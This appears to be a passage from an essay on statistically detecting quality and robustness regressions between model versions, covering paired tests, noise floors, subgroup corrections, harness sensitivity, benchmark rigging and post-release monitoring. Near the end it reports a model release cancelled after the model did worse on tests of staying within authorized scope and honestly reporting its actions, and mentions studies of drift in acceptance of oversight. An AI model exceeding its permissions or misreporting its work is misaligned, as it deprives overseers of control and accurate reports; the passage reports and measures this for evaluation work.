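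Kaplan (2026) used this approach in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tests methods that make a model cheaper to run. An AI judge rated each answer on a seven-point scale. Kaplan set the tolerance at 0.3 points and wrote a prediction for each method into the analysis script before generating any answers.

A tolerance also lets the team conclude that nothing important was lost. Kaplan counts a cheaper version as equivalent to the original only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. Failing to find a significant drop isn't enough, because a small test would miss most drops. A version that stored its weights at 4-bit precision met this criterion.

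### Comparing the models item by item

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 items:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 220 |

On a 1,000-item benchmark, the score rises from 70% to 72% because the new model gets 80 items right that the old one got wrong, and 60 wrong that the old one got right. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only those 140 items. If the models are equally accurate, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The number of gains then averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5.9, so 80 is not unusual. The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven under that assumption, is about 11%. By the usual 5% standard, the team can't rule out that the improvement is luck. If the same two points had come from 20 gains and no losses, the p-value would be about two in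 a million.

Pairing the two models' answers on the same 1,000 items makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the two-point difference is 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 if the models had answered different sets of that size.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of the test to versions of Llama and Mistral models that need fewer computing resources. With about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3 points. They also found that the number of changed outcomes is a poor guide to whether a model got worse. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that used 8-bit numbers in different places changed 8.7% and 9.0% of outcomes, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.8 points.

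### Measuring the noise floor

Some outcomes change even when the model stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice at temperature zero with identical settings, 1.3% of outcomes changed. With different hardware or software, still at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences changed 2.4–2.8%. With slightly random sampling, about 20% of outcomes on MMLU-Pro changed from run to run. The 14% in the example would therefore be far above the noise at temperature zero but below the noise with random sampling, so the team should run each model at least twice with the same setup it uses for the comparison.

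Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the old and new models' chances of getting item i right. If runs are independent, the expected share of outcomes that differ between the models is

½ × (old model's disagreement with itself + new model's disagreement with itself) + average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where a model's disagreement with itself is the share of items on which two of its runs differ. If that share is 9% for the old model and 7% for the new one, the noise floor is 8%, and the other 6 points come from real changes. They could be 60 items that went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, or 240 items on which the chance of success moved by 50 points. If each model disagreed with itself on 14% of items, the whole churn could be noise.

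Running the same model twice also checks the test itself, since the average difference between the runs should be zero apart from chance. Kaplan added a second check of this kind, using a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. This check exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

Repeated runs make the comparison more sensitive too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation in a model's answers from variation due to the benchmark's choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats. Pairing alone or averaging repeated runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4 points.

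Averaging over repeats helps most when the models are closely related, though it can't make up for having too few questions. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that variation in the answers was about six times as large as variation from the questions. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

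### Splitting the items into subgroups

Performance losses can vary greatly between kinds of task. In Kaplan's tests, storing the weights at 3-bit precision lowered scores by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A method that skips some of the network's layers lowered the score on English prose by only 0.7 points, but it cut the number of mathematics problems solved from 19 of 27 to 6.

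Accuracy measured on a small group of test items is imprecise. If a model gets 35 of 50 items right, its accuracy is 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 13 points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 5 points takes about 320 items. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers the Wilson interval, which is better for small samples and runs from 56% to 81% here. Comparing two models on the same items doesn't solve the problem. If the new model gets eight items wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong, accuracy on the 50 items falls by 12 points, but the p-value is 0.11.

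Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 40 groups and a 5% threshold, two will look significant on average even if nothing has changed. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, applies this correction to 36 comparisons on each benchmark.

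The correction makes real losses harder to detect. In a group of 50 items, even ten losses and no gains, a drop of 20 percentage points, would not meet the first threshold in a two-sided test. A team should therefore name a few important groups in advance and collect enough items for each.

Kübler and colleagues test whether the largest of many accuracy drops is too large to be luck. They standardize the drop on each task and take the largest. Then they simulate the experiment many times, deciding each changed outcome by a coin toss, and count how often the largest simulated drop is at least as big. For a version of Llama with 8-bit weights, overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points (p = 0.21), but the largest standardized drop on a single task was significant (p = 0.014). They tested 13 altered versions, though, so this result could be a false alarm.

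### Searching for weak groups automatically

People can only split a test into groups they think of. To find other groups, a program can describe each item by features such as topic, length and language, then look for the combinations where the new model's score drops most. OODSelect does a similar search over individual examples.

Such a search tests far more groups than a person would. Twenty yes-or-no features give 760 groups defined by two features each, so a 5% significance threshold would flag 38 of them on average if nothing had changed. A search with no restrictions could return the 60 items that only the old model got right, on which accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

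The program picks a group because its drop is large, so part of that drop is usually luck. The team should search one half of the items, write down what defines the group found there, and test that group on the other half. Testing on newly written items that fit the description is even better, because it also shows whether the description captures the cause.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. A preliminary run covered seven tendencies, such as whether the model accepts human oversight. The overall score did not move, but two tendencies appeared to shift. Having picked those two after seeing the results, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results on the new ones. Each tendency had 30 questions with six wordings each, and the analysis treated the 30 questions,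 not the 180 wordings, as the independent units. The study concerns dispositions rather than robustness, but the statistical problem is the same.

#### Harmony

Automatic grouping can also show how well an average represents a benchmark's subject. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, group questions that lead a model to similar output probabilities, then compute a score called Harmony. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the benchmark and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, the group gets a weight

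pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

where μ is overall accuracy and b is a scale based on how much the groups' accuracies typically differ. The weights add up to 1. With k groups,

Harmony = −(1 / log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is 1 when the groups are equal in size and accuracy, and lower when one group dominates or accuracy is uneven.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They found that ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, consists mostly of biology questions. When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. Larger models had lower Harmony in the Qwen and Llama families and higher Harmony in the Gemma and OLMo families, so scale does not reliably make performance more even.

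Harmony is useful for judging benchmarks but not for detecting a decline. The scale b grows with the gaps between groups, so the score doesn't change when all the gaps widen by the same factor. In the invented test with 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, accuracy on rare cases fell from 80% to 50%, but Harmony computed over those two groups is 0.17 for both the old model and the new one. A team also needs to report each group's accuracy.

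### Altering inputs and recording confidence

To test sensitivity to typing errors, rewording or irrelevant text, the team should give both models the same altered items, after checking that the alterations haven't changed the correct answers. It can then compare the models on the altered items alone using McNemar's test. If the newer model scores significantly lower on these items despite a higher headline score, its robustness to these changes has declined in absolute terms. The average over altered items can also hide large swings on individual items, so the team should compute the loss on the worst tenth of items, corrected for noise. For agents, the repeated runs can also be used to calculate pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

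Recording confidence adds little work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the usual calibration measures need only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each item, so developers could report calibration on most current benchmarks immediately. Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended writing, because many different answers can be right. The team should choose in advance the prompt and the type of confidence to record, and should also compare how confident each model is when it is wrong.

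### When the ranking depends on the test

A comparison of two models under the same test conditions may not hold under other conditions. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. The scoring used either the answer in the model's text or the option the model gave the highest probability. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, and four models each came first under at least one combination.

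Two of the four won only once each, one by a single question and the other by three. The other two shared the remaining 24 wins, with typical leads of about 180 and 100 questions. The winner depended mostly on whether the options were labelled with letters or digits. Some low scores may come from answers the software couldn't read, which Parupudi did not separate from wrong answers.

Parupudi also found that models next to each other in the ranking were tied on the questions where neither model's result ever changed. This evidence is weaker than it seems because only 72 to 336 questions per pair met that condition, and adding more combinations would leave even fewer. A team comparing two models would learn more by repeating the comparison under several reasonable setups and reporting how often the order reverses.

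A lead can be fragile under a single setup too. In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) checks whether the model with the better average also meets three conditions:

- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across tasks.
- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

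The fragility rate is the share of model pairs that fail at least one of these tests. Among the top models on ten leaderboards, just over half of all pairs failed, and the rate ranged from 39% for MMLU to 75% for a time-series forecasting benchmark. On MMLU, the rate was highest among the top ten models, and using 7 subjects instead of 57 made little difference.

The rate is high partly because a pair counts as failing if it fails any one of the three tests. On MMLU, 23% to 35% of pairs failed each test. A lead can be real even if it fails a test, since a model can have a better average by winning a few tasks by a wide margin. The win rate is the most useful of the three for detecting a decline. If a new model beats its predecessor on only 55% of tasks, the team should test whether the losses on the rest are larger than chance would explain.

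### Rigging and private questions

A developer can inflate a model's average score by training it on a few of the benchmark's tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats this as a form of election manipulation, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. It calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to put a given model in first place.

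The best way to raise a plain average is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model is two points behind the leader on a benchmark with 57 subjects. It needs 57 × 2 = 114 more points in total to catch up, so raising three subjects from 60% to 100% is enough.

| Benchmark | Median number of tasks, plain average | Median number of tasks, mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |
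| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |

A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. It is harder to rig because a large gain on one task helps only by moving the model past others on that task, but adding or removing other models can change the ranking. The analysis assumes that training on a task raises the score on that task to 100% and leaves other scores unchanged, which makes rigging look easier than it is.

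A private test set can show whether a public score is inflated, provided its questions are as difficult as the public ones. If the model does worse on the private set, contamination checks can help explain why. But a private set becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions of a model, because each time they keep a version that scored well, they select partly for luck. One safeguard is the Ladder, a leaderboard method that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, which updates the best score only when the improvement exceeds a set margin.

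### What developers disclose and act on

Developers publish many capability results. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 416 benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. After filtering, it rated 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains and how many strong models are tested on them. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first and GSM8K ranked 140th.

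Zhu and colleagues would keep saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K as basic checks. These benchmarks also suit paired comparisons, because few outcomes change by chance when both models get nearly everything right. If only 2% of 1,000 outcomes change, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.45 percentage points.

Calibration results are much rarer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in their review of nine model families. The review includes no GPT-6 models, and it covers only what developers publish, so it doesn't show what they test privately.

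Private tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

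These failures concern whether the model respects its limits and is honest about its actions, so they are failures of alignment rather than robustness. The decision still counts against a strong version of Premise 1, because OpenAI rejected a model that people expected to be more capable. OpenAI also had specific tests and a comparison with the earlier model, whereas it had no specific test for sycophancy before the 2025 GPT-4o update. One such case doesn't show that developers routinely reject models for doing worse on robustness tests.

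### Monitoring after release

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and companies fine-tune models for their own purposes. In a study Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The team can catch such changes by rerunning a fixed set of items on a schedule. A weekly test at the 5% level would give two or three false alarms a year, so the team should use a stricter threshold or confirm each alarm with new items.

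Monitoring should cover every setting users can choose. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved the same as one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share grew. These are again changes in disposition, but a robustness test run only with reasoning on could miss a loss in the same way.

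The team has to sample recent requests and grade the model's answers, because a fixed test set cannot show that users have begun to ask different questions.

### Limits of the plan

The full plan takes a lot of compute. Testing two models on 1,000 items, with four versions of each item and ten runs of each version, produces 80,000 answers, and with agents each answer may require a long task. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items.

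Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro almost in half by dropping most of the questions on which the original model's result stayed the same across ten runs with slight randomness. The smaller set kept 86% of the outcomes that changed in a 4-bit version of the model. But the dropped questions include ones that the original model always got right, and a loss on those is least likely to be due to chance. Small sets can also make rankings less stable. When Parupudi used random sets of 100 questions, the average number of models that could come first rose from four to about five.

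AI judges make grading cheaper but add errors. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. A reported standard error of one point could really be two or three points. Using the same judge for both models removes any bias that affects them equally, but not a bias towards one model's style.

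Robustness scores can also become targets. If developers choose models by their accuracy on misspelled questions, or train on such questions, that accuracy may rise without the models becoming more robust to other changes, as happened when researchers trained BERT on examples like those in HANS. Teams should therefore keep some types of test changes private and replace them regularly.

The hardest limit to overcome is that a team can only test changes that someone has thought of. Even if a model makes no errors in 300 independent trials under a new condition, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. For a condition that nobody tried, the team has no estimate and may first learn of a loss in robustness from users.
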